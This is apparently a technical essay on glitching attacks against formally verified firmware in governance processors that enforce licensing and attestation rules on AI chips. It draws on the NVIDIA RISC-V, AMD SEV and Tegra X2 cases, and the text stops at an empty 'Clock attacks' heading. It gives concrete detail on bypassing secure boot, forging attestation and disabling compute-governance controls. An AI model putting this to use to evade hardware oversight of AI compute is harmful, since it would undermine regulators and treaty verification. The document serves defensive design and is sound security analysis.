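# Fault injection attacks against formally verified code on chips their owners can physically reach

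## What software proofs assume about the hardware

Fault injection, or glitching, means deliberately disturbing a working chip so that it briefly departs from its specified behaviour. An attacker may dip the supply voltage, feed the chip an irregular clock, or aim an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at the silicon. Such attacks are a particular problem for formally verified code, which has been mathematically proved to meet a specification. The proof assumes that the processor executes every instruction as its designers specified, and a glitch violates that assumption.

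The problem is worst when the person holding the chip wants to defeat the code on it. This would be the case for a governance processor, a small processor on or beside an AI chip that checks or enforces rules on the chip's use, such as a rule that the chip may run only under a current licence. The proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) call it a guarantee processor and join it to a tamper-protected enclosure, because the chip's owner is one of the expected attackers.

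### From power-on to running software

A governance processor runs firmware, which is software that directly controls a device's hardware. The first code to run is the boot ROM, which is fixed in the silicon, so nobody can fix mistakes in it after manufacture. Later firmware usually sits in rewritable memory, so the chip needs a way to tell the manufacturer's firmware from anyone else's. Chips usually do this with secure boot, in which each stage checks a digital signature on the next stage before running it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given piece of data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

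NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most large AI models run) start in stages, with a yes-or-no authentication check before each new stage runs. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for the Hopper and Blackwell generations. As soon as the GPU has power, a dedicated security processor starts from a boot ROM that cannot be changed, independently of the host computer. The host then sends it a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash (a short fingerprint of the firmware), a public key and a signature. If the signature is good, the security processor starts that firmware, which then authenticates and launches the software that manages the GPU.

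People outside the chip depend on its start-up decisions through attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it is running. A regulator or cloud customer who receives an attestation cannot observe the start-up. If the stage that measures and reports the software runs incorrectly, the report can be false even though its signature is genuine.

All this code ends up as machine instructions. The instruction set architecture (ISA), such as RISC-V, Arm or x86, specifies what each instruction does, including which registers (the processor's small internal stores for working values) it reads and writes and which instruction comes next. People who write programs, compilers and proofs work from the ISA and mostly ignore the circuits that implement it.

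### The theorem is a conditional

A test compares a program's results on some inputs with the expected ones, while a formal proof shows, in steps that a computer can check, that no run of the program on any input leads to a forbidden result. The proof requires a mathematical definition of what each step of the program does, called a formal semantics. For machine code, that definition comes from the ISA.

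Let P be the program and let Σ be the set of behaviours that count as acceptable. The usual theorem then has this form:

> For every run r of P: if the hardware follows the ISA throughout r, then r is in Σ.

When people call a program "proved secure", they tend to leave out the assumption that the processor follows its ISA. This does little harm when the attacker is remote and can only send data to the program, because a processor within its rated temperature, voltage and clock speed follows its ISA nearly all the time. The assumption deserves much more attention when the attacker controls the power supply.

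Consider a secure boot stage reduced to four lines:

```
1   ok = verify(image, signature, key)
2   if ok = 0, go to line 4
3   run image
4   stop
```

Suppose that someone has proved two facts about the machine code for these lines. The function `verify` returns 1 when the signature is valid for this image under this key, and 0 otherwise. Control reaches line 3 only when `ok` is 1. Together they yield the property that matters, that the chip never runs an image without a valid signature. (Whether somebody could forge a valid signature is a question for cryptography, and a proof about the code leaves it open.)

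Now the chip's owner supplies his own image with an invalid signature. `verify` runs correctly and returns 0. Line 2 is a single conditional branch, and the ISA requires the processor to jump to line 4. At that moment the owner injects a fault that makes the branch do nothing, which is called an instruction skip. The processor continues to the next instruction in memory, which belongs to line 3, and runs the owner's image.

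The proof remains correct. The processor reached line 3 with `ok` equal to 0, a state that the prover had rightly shown to be unreachable under the ISA, because it took one step that the ISA does not allow. Every other step followed the ISA, but the theorem's guarantee covers only runs in which every step does. The fault therefore does not refute the theorem, but it leaves the designer with no guarantee about this run. The run may still end well, for instance if the fault strikes an instruction that had no influence on the decision, though the theorem does not determine which faults are harmless.

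The attacker also didn't have to interfere with the signature check's arithmetic on very large numbers, because the decision to accept the image depends on one value and one branch. Rearranging the code moves this weak point but doesn't remove it. If the compiler lays out the instructions so that the processor must jump to accept the image and otherwise falls through to the stop, skipping the branch only causes a refusal. But a fault that changes `ok` from 0 to 1 just before the branch would still let the image in, even though the branch would work as specified.

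In *LAPSE*, a 2026 workshop paper, Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues argue that any of the typical effects of fault injection (corrupted memory, corrupted registers, altered instructions and skipped instructions) is likely to make a proof about machine code inapplicable. They add that proofs about source code in a language such as C cannot express an event like "the branch on line 2 did nothing", because source code contains no machine instructions or registers. They propose adding faults to the semantics and proving the program again, which changes the condition of the theorem.

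### Functional correctness and the absence of run-time errors

Proofs also differ in what they put into Σ, and the phrase "formally verified" covers very different amounts of it.

A proof that a program has no run-time errors rules out a fixed list of faults that would be wrong in any program, such as reading past the end of an array or overflowing an arithmetic variable. The verification tool supplies this list, so the developers need not specify what their program is for. Such a proof is useful because attackers who send malformed data have long relied on these errors. However, it does not show that the program does what it is meant to do, and a version of `verify` that returned 1 for every image would pass.

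Functional correctness is the stronger property that the program does what a specification of its purpose requires. In the example, the specification would be the two facts about `verify` and line 3. The developers of seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other software may access), point out that functional correctness implies the absence of buffer overflows, memory leaks and similar errors. It does not cover anything the specification omits. If the specification requires a valid signature but not a recent version number, a correct program will accept an old, properly signed release with a known vulnerability. Specifications often omit time and memory use as well.

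A functional-correctness proof excludes many more bad behaviours than a proof that run-time errors are absent, but both assume that the hardware follows the ISA, so the skipped branch defeats both. Proving that run-time errors are absent can even leave a program less protected against faults. Ada, a language common in avionics, normally inserts run-time checks, for instance that an array index is within range. Electronic Design's *Ada and RISC-V Secure Nvidia's Future* explains that developers who have proved that an index can never be out of range can leave the check out because it is unnecessary. That is true only if the hardware follows the ISA, and the check might have caught an index that a glitch had corrupted.

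### What seL4 and CompCert state about their own proofs

Developers of verified systems openly state what their proofs assume about the hardware. For the seL4 kernel, *What the Proofs Assume* says "we assume the hardware works correctly", which means that nobody has tampered with it, it behaves as the formal model predicts, and it runs within its operating conditions. If the hardware is faulty, or a cosmic ray changes memory, "the correctness predictions of our proof do not apply". Most glitching methods violate the assumption by briefly pushing the chip outside its operating conditions.

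Their other assumptions concern software and devices close to the hardware:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and a similar amount on other architectures, are correct.
- The code that manages caches and address translation is correct too.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are absent or well behaved.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has loaded the kernel correctly and left it in a consistent initial state.

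For a governance processor, the assumption about boot code needs as much care as the one about hardware. The kernel's proof applies only once the right kernel is in memory, and secure boot has to put it there. An owner who glitches line 2 of the example during start-up can replace the verified kernel with another, so he never needs to inject a fault while the verified kernel is running.

Some of these assumptions are no longer needed. *seL4*, an earlier report on the verification, listed the compiler among the things assumed to be correct. The developers have since verified the compiled binary automatically on several architectures, so nobody has to trust the compiler or linker on those architectures. They think further proofs could, in principle, also remove the assumptions about assembly code, caches and boot code. However, they expect that some assumptions about the physical world will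 always remain, and that engineers will have to validate these by other means. Even a proof that a processor's circuit design implements the ISA would rest on the assumption that transistors behave like the logic gates in the design, and a glitch disturbs that behaviour.

The proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, has the same dependence on the hardware. Developers often prove properties of source code, but an ordinary compiler can invalidate the result by translating correct source into incorrect machine code. CompCert's central theorem rules this out. If the compiler turns a source program S into code C without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of C either matches one that the language allows for S or improves on it by doing something sensible where S would have gone wrong. So if every behaviour of S lies in a given set, every behaviour of C does too. Observable behaviour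 includes the program's input and output, its accesses to variables marked volatile, and whether and how it ends, but not its execution time or memory consumption.

Independent testing supports the correctness proof of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. Its manual quotes researchers who spent about six processor-years feeding randomly generated programs to a 2011 development version. In its middle stages, they found none of the wrong-code errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested. However, the proof ends at an abstract form of assembly language, and external tools without a correctness proof do the final assembling and linking. The proof also relies on definitions of each assembly instruction that the developers describe as "mathematically-precise renditions" of the relevant parts of the processor manuals. It does not establish that a given chip obeys the manual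 at a given instant.

### NVIDIA's verified firmware and the trap-vector register

In 2021 security researchers at NVIDIA publicly demonstrated an example of this gap in a commercial product. The company had announced in 2016 that it would replace Falcon, the small control processor inside its GPUs, with RISC-V processors. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), an NVIDIA chipset now typically contains 10 to 40 of these processors. They manage power, memory, video and security, and outside customers rarely notice them. They are close in size and position to what a governance processor would be.

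NVIDIA chose SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof, for some of its critical firmware. A programmer attaches contracts to each procedure, consisting of preconditions that callers must meet and postconditions that must hold when the procedure returns. The tools try to prove that the code respects these contracts. *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells SPARK, reports that NVIDIA proved the absence of run-time errors in its most critical components. For its root-of-trust applications, which secure boot depends on, NVIDIA also proved conformance to a specification.

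NVIDIA's red team, employees who attack the company's products to find weaknesses, examined firmware written in SPARK. Alex Matrosov and Adam Zabrocki presented the work in August 2021 at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021), they translated the compiled firmware back into readable code and, while studying it, found a weakness in the RISC-V specification itself. They then glitched an NVIDIA chip to exploit the weakness.

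The weakness concerned mtvec, the register that holds the machine trap-vector base address, which locates the code for handling traps. A trap is a forced jump that a processor makes when something exceptional happens, such as an illegal instruction or a device interrupt. The talk *Glitching RISC-V chips* (Matrosov and Zabrocki, 2021) described the register's specification as ambiguous and traced possible fault injection vulnerabilities to that ambiguity. The public vulnerability record *CVE-2021-1104* (CVE Program, 2021), which NVIDIA filed five days after the talk, states more specifically that the RISC-V manual did not define the register's initial state. The record lists information disclosure, data tampering and denial of service as possible results. It gives the affected product as the register in the RISC-V manual, in all versions, and does not name a particular chip.

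An undefined starting value in the register that holds the trap handler's address is generally harmless in a fault-free run. Start-up code writes a proper address there early on, and the old content doesn't matter if no trap occurs before then. A fault can cause a trap too soon or prevent the write. When the trap occurs, the processor jumps to whatever address the register contains, and if the attacker can influence what is stored at that address, the processor runs the attacker's code. The fault violates the requirement that instructions behave as the ISA specifies, but every step after it can still conform to the manual, because the ISA leaves the register's starting value undefined.

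The proof showed that no input could cause an overflow or an access outside the permitted range in the firmware. This ruled out many of the ways software could cause an unexpected trap. The proof did not cover traps with a physical cause, or the content of a register before any software had written to it. Moy, who leads static analysis at AdaCore, acknowledges that the tool also does not detect memory exhaustion or check timing constraints or robustness against cosmic rays in satellites. Nor does it check for glitches, which are similar to faults caused by cosmic rays except that the attacker chooses when they occur.

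Moy concludes that the attackers had to look beyond the software because of the proofs. That is plausible, but his evidence is one team's experience with one company's product, he works for the firm that sells the proof tool, and he does not report how hard the team had first searched the firmware for ordinary bugs. A single successful attack is enough, however, to establish that proving the firmware free of run-time errors did not keep out an attacker who could glitch the chip. A better manual would not have fully fixed the problem either, because a defined starting value for mtvec sends an early trap to a known place but does not protect the branch on line 2.

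NVIDIA has since extended its use of proof. At Black Hat and DEF CON in August 2025, Zabrocki and Marko Mitic, who manages the company's core RISC-V team, described the security design of its control processors. The abstract of the DEF CON talk, *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025), lists a purpose-built separation kernel, a small program that divides a processor's software into isolated partitions, along with the company's own secure boot and attestation. *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (Security Point Break, 2025), a report on the Black Hat session, adds that the separation kernel and the immutable boot ROM are written in SPARK. The boot ROM is a sensible target for proof because no later update can correct it. It is also a natural target for a glitch because it is where the chip first decides whether to accept a signature.

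Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale* quotes Mitic, from the DEF CON recording, on the limits of the method. When SPARK code calls a routine in C or assembly, the tool proves that the preconditions hold at the call. The postconditions need testing, because the foreign code guarantees nothing. In Mitic's words, "you would test for what you cannot prove". Verified code depends on the processor in much the same way as it depends on a foreign routine. The ISA manual gives a postcondition for each instruction, and the proof relies on all of them, but only work on the physical chip can show how well they hold when somebody disturbs it.

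Most of the hardware features that NVIDIA presented in 2025 address attacks through software. Memory tagging detects stray memory accesses, and control-flow integrity stops an attacker from making the program take unintended jumps. Control-flow integrity would probably miss the skipped branch in the example, because going from line 2 to line 3 is legitimate whenever the signature is valid. *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?*, Conference Intel's unsigned summary of the Black Hat talk, lists "hardware glitch protections" among the company's defences. This is weak evidence, because the summary misspells Mitic's name and does not describe which faults the protections detect or how anyone tested them, and NVIDIA's own abstract for DEF CON does not mention them.

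## Describing an attacker who owns the chip

To judge a protection against glitching, one must first decide what the attacker can do. Security engineers record this in a threat model, which covers who the attacker is, what he can touch, what he knows, how long he has and what would count as success. Designers who reuse an existing security processor tend to adopt its threat model too. In many products the owner is the person to protect, but the owner of a governance processor is the likely attacker, so its threat model has to start with him.

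### What the owner can do

The owner controls the supply voltage, the cooling, any clock signal that enters the chip from outside, and every wire on the circuit board around it. He can reset the chip whenever he likes. Since he bought it legally, he has years to work on it, and he can buy more of the same model to practise on. Ruining a few of them costs him money but doesn't end the attack.

The owner may also have the exact firmware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want flexHEG devices to be fully open source so that rival states can check them for backdoors. Before touching a chip, the owner could then search the machine code for the most useful instruction to skip. Keeping the code secret would offer only limited protection. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, took over the secure processor in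 AMD's server chips without needing to know the internal structure of its boot ROM.

Unlimited retries change the odds a great deal. Suppose that each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, a single attempt almost always fails. With 1,000 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. A protection that makes p ten times smaller makes the attacker wait about ten times as long. An increase from one hour to ten is only a nuisance unless something also limits the number of attempts or makes each one expensive.

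A threat model for a governance processor might read like this:

> The attacker owns N chips of this model and has T months. He controls their power, external clock, temperature and external signals, and can reset them without limit. He has the source code and machine code of all firmware. He does not have the manufacturer's private signing keys and cannot forge signatures. He succeeds if an accelerator does work the rules forbid, or if an inspector accepts a false statement about the work it did.

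The designer has to choose N and T, and both should be large. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and a company of that size could easily set aside a hundred for experiments. The threat model should also state whether the attacker may open the package and alter the silicon, because this determines how much depends on the tamper-protected enclosure.

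A thief has the same physical access to an accelerator as its owner, but he usually wants a secret stored in it, such as the weights of an AI model. A chip that erases its secrets when someone tampers with it defeats him. An owner who wants to run forbidden work may not care about those secrets as long as the chip still computes. The thief also has to get past guards and cameras, which the owner controls.

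A cloud tenant, who rents time on the chip, can run software on it but normally cannot touch its power supply. A remote hacker has even less access and must find a bug in software that accepts data from the network. Formal proofs are most useful against these two. However, software can sometimes inject faults too, because some processors let privileged software adjust the supply voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels cite several groups who used such an interface on Intel processors to cause faults inside protected programs. Software on the host computer should therefore be unable to change a governance processor's voltage or clock.

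### What one fault could give the owner

The designer also needs a list of what the processor protects, including fuses and a version counter. Fuses are one-time switches in the silicon that record permanent settings, such as whether the debug port, which engineers use to inspect a running chip, is open. The version counter records the oldest firmware release that the chip may accept.

| What the processor protects | What one successful fault could give the owner | How long the benefit lasts |
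|---|---|---|
| Signature checks on firmware and rule updates | The chip runs his firmware or adopts his rules | Until the next start-up for firmware; possibly longer for stored rules |
| Fuse and debug settings | The chip treats a locked debug port as open, so he can read memory and change values in a running program | Usually until the next reset, since the fuses themselves stay the same |
| Version counter | The chip accepts an old, properly signed release with a known bug, which he then exploits through software | As long as the old release runs |
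| Clock and licence expiry | An expired licence passes as current | Until the next check, or longer if the fault corrupts the stored time |
| Usage counters | The count fails to rise or returns to a lower value, so he can do more work than the limit allows | Permanently, if nobody else has a record of the count |
| Rule decisions | One forbidden job runs | One job |
| Attestation keys | His code reads the key, and he can sign false reports on any computer | Until inspectors stop accepting the key |

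A faulted rule decision is probably the least valuable of these to the owner. He has to repeat the attack for every job, and if each success takes hundreds of crashes, he may lose more computing time than he gains. A fault in secure boot is much more valuable because it lets him run firmware that bypasses the licence, the counters and the rules together, and an accelerator can run for weeks between restarts. Once he has copied an attestation key, he no longer needs the chip, and a firmware update can't remove his copy.

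A single fault rarely reveals a key directly. More often it lets the owner's code run when the key is readable, so the start-up checks also protect the keys. If the budget for protection is limited, it makes sense for a designer to spend it on those checks first.

### Why crashing the processor may be enough

Many glitches that miss their target crash the chip. A crash is useless to an attacker who needs the processor to run his code or sign his report, but it may be enough if the accelerator keeps running without the governance processor.

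Suppose a small processor beside the accelerator reads usage figures and sends a stop command when the licence runs out. If the owner crashes this processor or holds it in reset, the accelerator never receives the command. The owner doesn't need precise timing or any knowledge of the firmware to do this. A proof that the firmware always sends the command on time doesn't prevent the attack, because the firmware isn't running.

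The system should instead fail closed, so that the accelerator stops when the governance processor stops. To do this, the accelerator must run only while its permission keeps being renewed. Petrie and colleagues propose a slow version of this, in which the processor blocks the chip unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This works only if the chip is also blocked when the processor stops working.

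The interlock design that Petrie and Aarne describe could achieve this. It puts a component controlled by the governance processor on the accelerator's main data path, so that all data and instructions must enter through it. If the component stops forwarding them, the accelerator runs out of work. Encryption makes the interlock harder to bypass. The governance processors control the exchange of keys between devices, so an owner who wires around an interlock that has stopped forwarding can't decrypt the data, and other devices should reject his connections.

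An interlock doesn't automatically fail closed, though. Petrie and Aarne mention an easier version in which the interlock only reads a buffer on the data path and leaves the encryption to other hardware. If the buffer still forwards data after the processor that reads it has crashed, the accelerator keeps working. The designer has to make forwarding depend on a fresh decision by the processor and test what happens when no decision arrives.

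The interlock's position also matters. The network interface controller is a promising place, because it connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre and a third party could replace it without redesigning the accelerator. In NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, however, 72 GPUs exchange data over separate links that bypass these controllers. A dead controller would cut the rack off from other racks and so stop a very large training run, but a job that fits inside one rack could perhaps continue.

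An interlock closer to the chip would cover more traffic but add more overhead. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that, on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, encrypting traffic to the wider network would take the equivalent of 0.5% of the chip's computing power, encrypting the fast links between GPUs about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to the GPU's memory about 11%.

Failing closed also causes problems for honest owners. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. A governance processor that halts its accelerator whenever it crashes would add to these interruptions, and a saboteur could halt a data centre by crashing many of these processors. Operators will probably ask for an override, which would also need protection because a fault might trigger it.

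Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. They intend this mainly as a defence against backdoors, but it would also catch a fault that changed the output of only one processor. The owner would then have a reason to attack the circuit that compares the outputs, and Aarne and Petrie accept that both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around that circuit.

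### Covert and overt adversaries

How much protection the system needs also depends on whether the owner minds getting caught. The flexHEG proposals call an attacker covert if he breaks the rules only when he expects to escape detection, and overt if he is willing to break them openly.

Petrie and Aarne treat an AI company under domestic regulation as a covert attacker. It could tell only a few trusted employees, because others might report it, and it could tamper only in ways that inspectors would miss or with a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. A state that secretly violates a treaty is also a covert attacker, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the work. A state that openly abandons the treaty could assign thousands and set up a production line for modifying its accelerators.

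These adversaries correspond to two uses of the hardware, verification and enforcement. Verification produces evidence about what a chip has done, and only a covert adversary matters there, because an owner who cheats openly reveals the violation. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Enforcement has to prevent future misuse even by an owner who doesn't mind being caught, so Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the keys.

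Glitching fits this scheme poorly, because a disturbance that enters through the power supply might leave no mark, and after a successful glitch the chip's own records may come from the owner's code. Failed attempts are easier to notice, because hundreds or thousands of unexplained restarts look suspicious, but only if somebody other than the owner can see them. Petrie and Aarne suggest having accelerators frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any that stop sending it. Such a signal could expose a covert owner who practises on a registered chip in a known data centre, but not one who practises on an unregistered spare in a laboratory, and an overt owner could ignore it.

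The number of chips an attacker must compromise also depends on his aim. Petrie and Aarne point out that one device may be enough to steal sensitive data, while escaping a licensing rule might require modifying thousands or millions. They ask only that circumvention cost most actors more than it is worth, not that security be absolute. That standard is sensible, but a single stolen attestation key can make it harder to meet, because its holder can reuse the key without attacking another chip.

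### What the flexHEG proposals say about glitching

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attacks. They say the most common of these is a voltage glitch during the signature check. They want the governance processor to defend against "voltage glitching and similar attacks". They mention repeated checks as a common defence and propose sensors in the enclosure to detect voltage glitches and lasers. The requirement doesn't specify how many faults or attempts the processor should withstand, so a supplier could claim to meet it with very modest protection.

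They also consider using processors already on the GPU, whose security logic they say appears to be formally verified. These processors have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with because they share its silicon. But NVIDIA's red team has already used a glitch to bypass firmware of this kind, so the proofs do not establish whether the firmware would withstand an attack by the chip's owner.

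NVIDIA's confidential computing has a similar limit. It encrypts a customer's work on the GPU and provides attestation, so the customer need not fully trust the cloud operator. In April 2025, when the feature was in early access, Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA did not claim it was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. They thought that software checks based on it might be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to attack them would be hard to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access. NVIDIA may have changed its claims since then, so a designer should check the company's current security documentation before relying on the feature.

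### The precedent of AMD's secure processor

Researchers have already demonstrated attacks by a machine's operator on the processor that signs reports about that machine. AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016 to protect virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory, and AMD promised that even a malicious administrator at the data centre could not read the data. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate Arm processor inside the main chip, manages the encryption keys and signs the attestation reports. Like a governance processor, it is small, starts from a boot ROM and reports to outsiders on a machine whose operator they may not trust.

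When the secure processor starts, its boot ROM reads a public key from rewritable memory on the circuit board and compares the key's hash with values fixed in the ROM. If they match, the processor uses the key to check the signature on the next stage of firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels put their own key in the rewritable memory, signed their own firmware with it, and briefly lowered the supply voltage during the comparison. The processor usually rejected the key or crashed, but occasionally the fault made it accept the key. The signature check then worked correctly and accepted their firmware, because it was signed with that key.

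The attack succeeded on one chip from each of the three generations that supported SEV at the time, Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. Once the researchers had tuned it to the chip, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts worked, and the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 to 46.5 minutes. Successes were unevenly spread over time, so these averages do not give a worst case. The equipment cost about $42 and was small enough to leave inside a server, where it could retry automatically. Preparing the Zen 3 system took less than four hours.

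With their own code on the secure processor, the researchers could attack SEV in two ways. One was to replace the SEV firmware with a version that ignored a customer's ban on debugging and decrypted the virtual machine's memory on request. They demonstrated this on a Zen 2 system. Customers who checked the attestation report would not notice the change, because the report measured the virtual machine and not the firmware.

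Buhren and Krachenfels could also extract the chip's endorsement keys, which are used to sign its reports. An attacker with one of these keys can forge a report for a machine that has no protection and persuade a customer to trust it. He needs physical access to an SEV chip, which he can buy, but not to the server he wants to attack. They did not report trying this against a commercial cloud, but they published signatures over the title of their paper that anyone can check with AMD's public keys, which is good evidence that they had the endorsement keys.

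AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys in SEV-SNP, the newest version of SEV. There the signing key depends on the version numbers of the firmware, so an update produces a new key and customers can refuse reports signed with an old one. For a single version number v between 0 and 255, the chip starts from a secret s₂₅₅ and computes

> sᵥ = H(H(…H(s₂₅₅)…)), with H applied 255 − v times

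where H is a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Firmware that holds sᵥ can apply H again to get the secrets of older versions, but it cannot work backwards to those of newer ones. The real scheme chains several version numbers together in this way.

The boot ROM read the first version number from a label in the firmware file. The researchers labelled their own firmware with the highest possible number, and the boot ROM gave it secrets from the top of the chain. They used these to derive valid keys for every combination of firmware versions on their Zen 3 chip. The hash function worked as intended, but the scheme relied on the label being accurate, and they had glitched the signature check, which was the only thing that guaranteed this.

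Buhren and Krachenfels propose deriving the secrets from a hash of the firmware. An attacker's firmware would then receive its own secrets, which he couldn't use to impersonate AMD's firmware. However, every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the key, and the chip could no longer produce keys for older versions. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a governance processor, but the scheme depends on the boot ROM computing the hash correctly, so a fault in that computation would be the next concern.

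### What AMD has changed since

AMD responded that the attack had little real-world significance because it requires physical access, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. This is a fair point about replacing the firmware in a guarded server, but a weak answer to forged reports, because the attacker can do the physical work at home on his own chip.

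In August 2023 AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* confirmed that voltage glitches could also defeat secure boot on its Ryzen processors for personal computers, from Zen 1 to Zen 3. AMD rated the severity high but said physical attacks "are not part of the threat protection model" for these products. It suggested that computer makers investigate a defence using a separate security controller on the circuit board. Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), a database entry for an AMD bulletin, summarises a report of voltage glitching on a newer Ryzen processor, from the Zen 4 generation. AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model.

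In December 2025, AMD issued firmware fixes for several series of its EPYC server chips after academic researchers reported a physical attack that let them run their own code on the secure processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains that the attack needs physical access and falls outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, and that the company provided the fixes as an additional layer of defence. AMD does not say in the summary whether the researchers used glitching, so the fixes are not evidence that it has solved the 2021 problem. Firmware updates cannot repair the boot ROM in chips AMD has already sold.

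AMD treats a hostile administrator as a threat when he attacks through software. In May 2026, it scored a flaw 8.5 out of 10 because it could let an administrator run code on the secure processor and read or alter a customer's protected data (AMD, 2026). If the administrator gets the same result by disturbing the power supply, AMD considers the attack outside its threat model. A company that builds a governance processor from a part like this would have to add the missing physical protection itself and show that it works against someone who owns the chip.

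## How voltage, clock, electromagnetic and laser attacks cause faults

A processor gives correct results only if its signals arrive on time. Voltage and clock attacks make some signals arrive late, and electromagnetic pulses often do the same in one part of the chip. A laser can change a bit directly.

### The timing condition

A processor works in steps, and its clock sets the pace by ticking at regular intervals. At each tick, registers release the values they hold into a network of logic gates. The gates compute new values, and at the next tick other registers store whatever they find at their inputs. (Besides the registers that the ISA describes, a processor has thousands that no program can see.) A new value must be steady slightly before the tick, because a register can't reliably capture a signal that is still changing. Every path from one register to another therefore has to satisfy

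> T ≥ t_out + t_logic + t_setup

where T is the clock period, t_out is the delay before the first register's output changes after a tick, t_logic is the delay through the gates, and t_setup is how long the value must be steady before the next tick.

Suppose these three delays are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.05 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second). The path takes 0.85 ns, so it meets a clock period of 1 ns with 0.15 ns to spare. If the supply voltage dips, the transistors deliver less current, so the gates take longer to switch. If the dip slows the whole path by 25%, it takes 1.06 ns, and the value arrives too late.

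The register may then store the old value, or it may become metastable, hovering between 0 and 1 for a while before settling on either. In *SoK*, a survey of fault injection, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this state to a ball balanced on a hilltop that could roll into either of two valleys.

A moderate voltage dip corrupts only bits that travel along slow paths and were due to change at that clock tick. Signals on shorter paths still arrive in time, since one that normally takes 0.6 ns takes only 0.75 ns during the dip. A late signal does no harm if the old and new bits are the same. Which bits are corrupted depends on the instruction and its data, so a glitch can corrupt one instruction and leave those before and after it intact. A deeper dip makes so many signals late that the processor crashes.

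Buhren and Krachenfels observed this progression on AMD's secure processor. With genuine firmware installed, the chip usually started normally after a slight dip and usually failed after a deep one. They looked for useful faults in the narrow range between the two.

Manufacturers leave some spare time on every path to allow for heat, ageing and ordinary noise in the power supply. They keep it small in fast processors because it limits the clock speed. A governance processor probably doesn't need to be fast, so it could use a slower clock that leaves more spare time. With a clock period of 2 ns, the path in the example would have to slow by 135% before it failed. The owner would need a much deeper voltage dip, which is more likely to crash the chip. The extra time would not stop a laser from flipping a bit in memory.

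### Voltage attacks

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to cause a dip in a chip's supply voltage. An attacker can disturb the power entering the circuit board, briefly short the chip's supply line to ground, or send false commands to the voltage regulator, which produces the low voltage the chip needs. A brief rise in voltage can also cause a dip because, according to Liu and colleagues, it makes the supply oscillate, and the voltage then falls below its normal level.

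A voltage dip reaches everything in the same power domain, the part of a chip that shares one supply line. The attacker can't aim it at a particular circuit, so he has to choose the right moment. He needs an event he can observe from outside, such as the end of a reset, and a fairly constant delay between that event and the instruction he wants to disturb. Capacitors near the chip make the attack harder by smoothing the supply.

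The attacker needs access to the board's wiring but can leave the chip in its package. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment for voltage or clock glitching costs $50 to $600.

NVIDIA introduced the Tegra X2, a combined processor and graphics chip, in 2016. Tesla's driver-assistance computers and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system used it. Hackers had already glitched the X2's predecessor, the Tegra X1, in the Nintendo Switch, and Bittner and colleagues wanted to know whether the X2 was vulnerable too.

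A small boot processor starts the X2 from a boot ROM. The researchers found an undocumented loader, which NVIDIA used for testing, in a part of the ROM they could read. The loader accepts code over a serial connection and runs it without checking a signature. Fuses disable it in the chips NVIDIA sells, so the boot ROM reads the fuses and skips the loader. A voltage glitch during this check made the chip start the loader.

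The researchers' code then ran with the highest privileges and read out the whole boot ROM and the keys needed to decrypt the next stage of NVIDIA's firmware. The first two successes came after about eight hours of automated searching. Once the researchers had narrowed the search, the attack usually took less than two seconds. They concluded that a small device hidden inside a product could repeat the attack at every start-up.

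The loader had no signature check, so the attack didn't have to bypass one. A designer who protects only the signature checks in a governance processor could leave the same gap, so removing test functions from the final boot ROM is safer than relying on a fuse check to disable them.

NVIDIA repeated the experiments and confirmed that glitching affected the X2 and earlier chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures, but their paper reports no test of a newer chip. For chips already in use, NVIDIA suggested physical barriers on the circuit board, such as hard epoxy and metal shields over the supply lines. The researchers replied that an attacker who wanted to exploit only one device could move its chip to his own board.

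### Clock attacks

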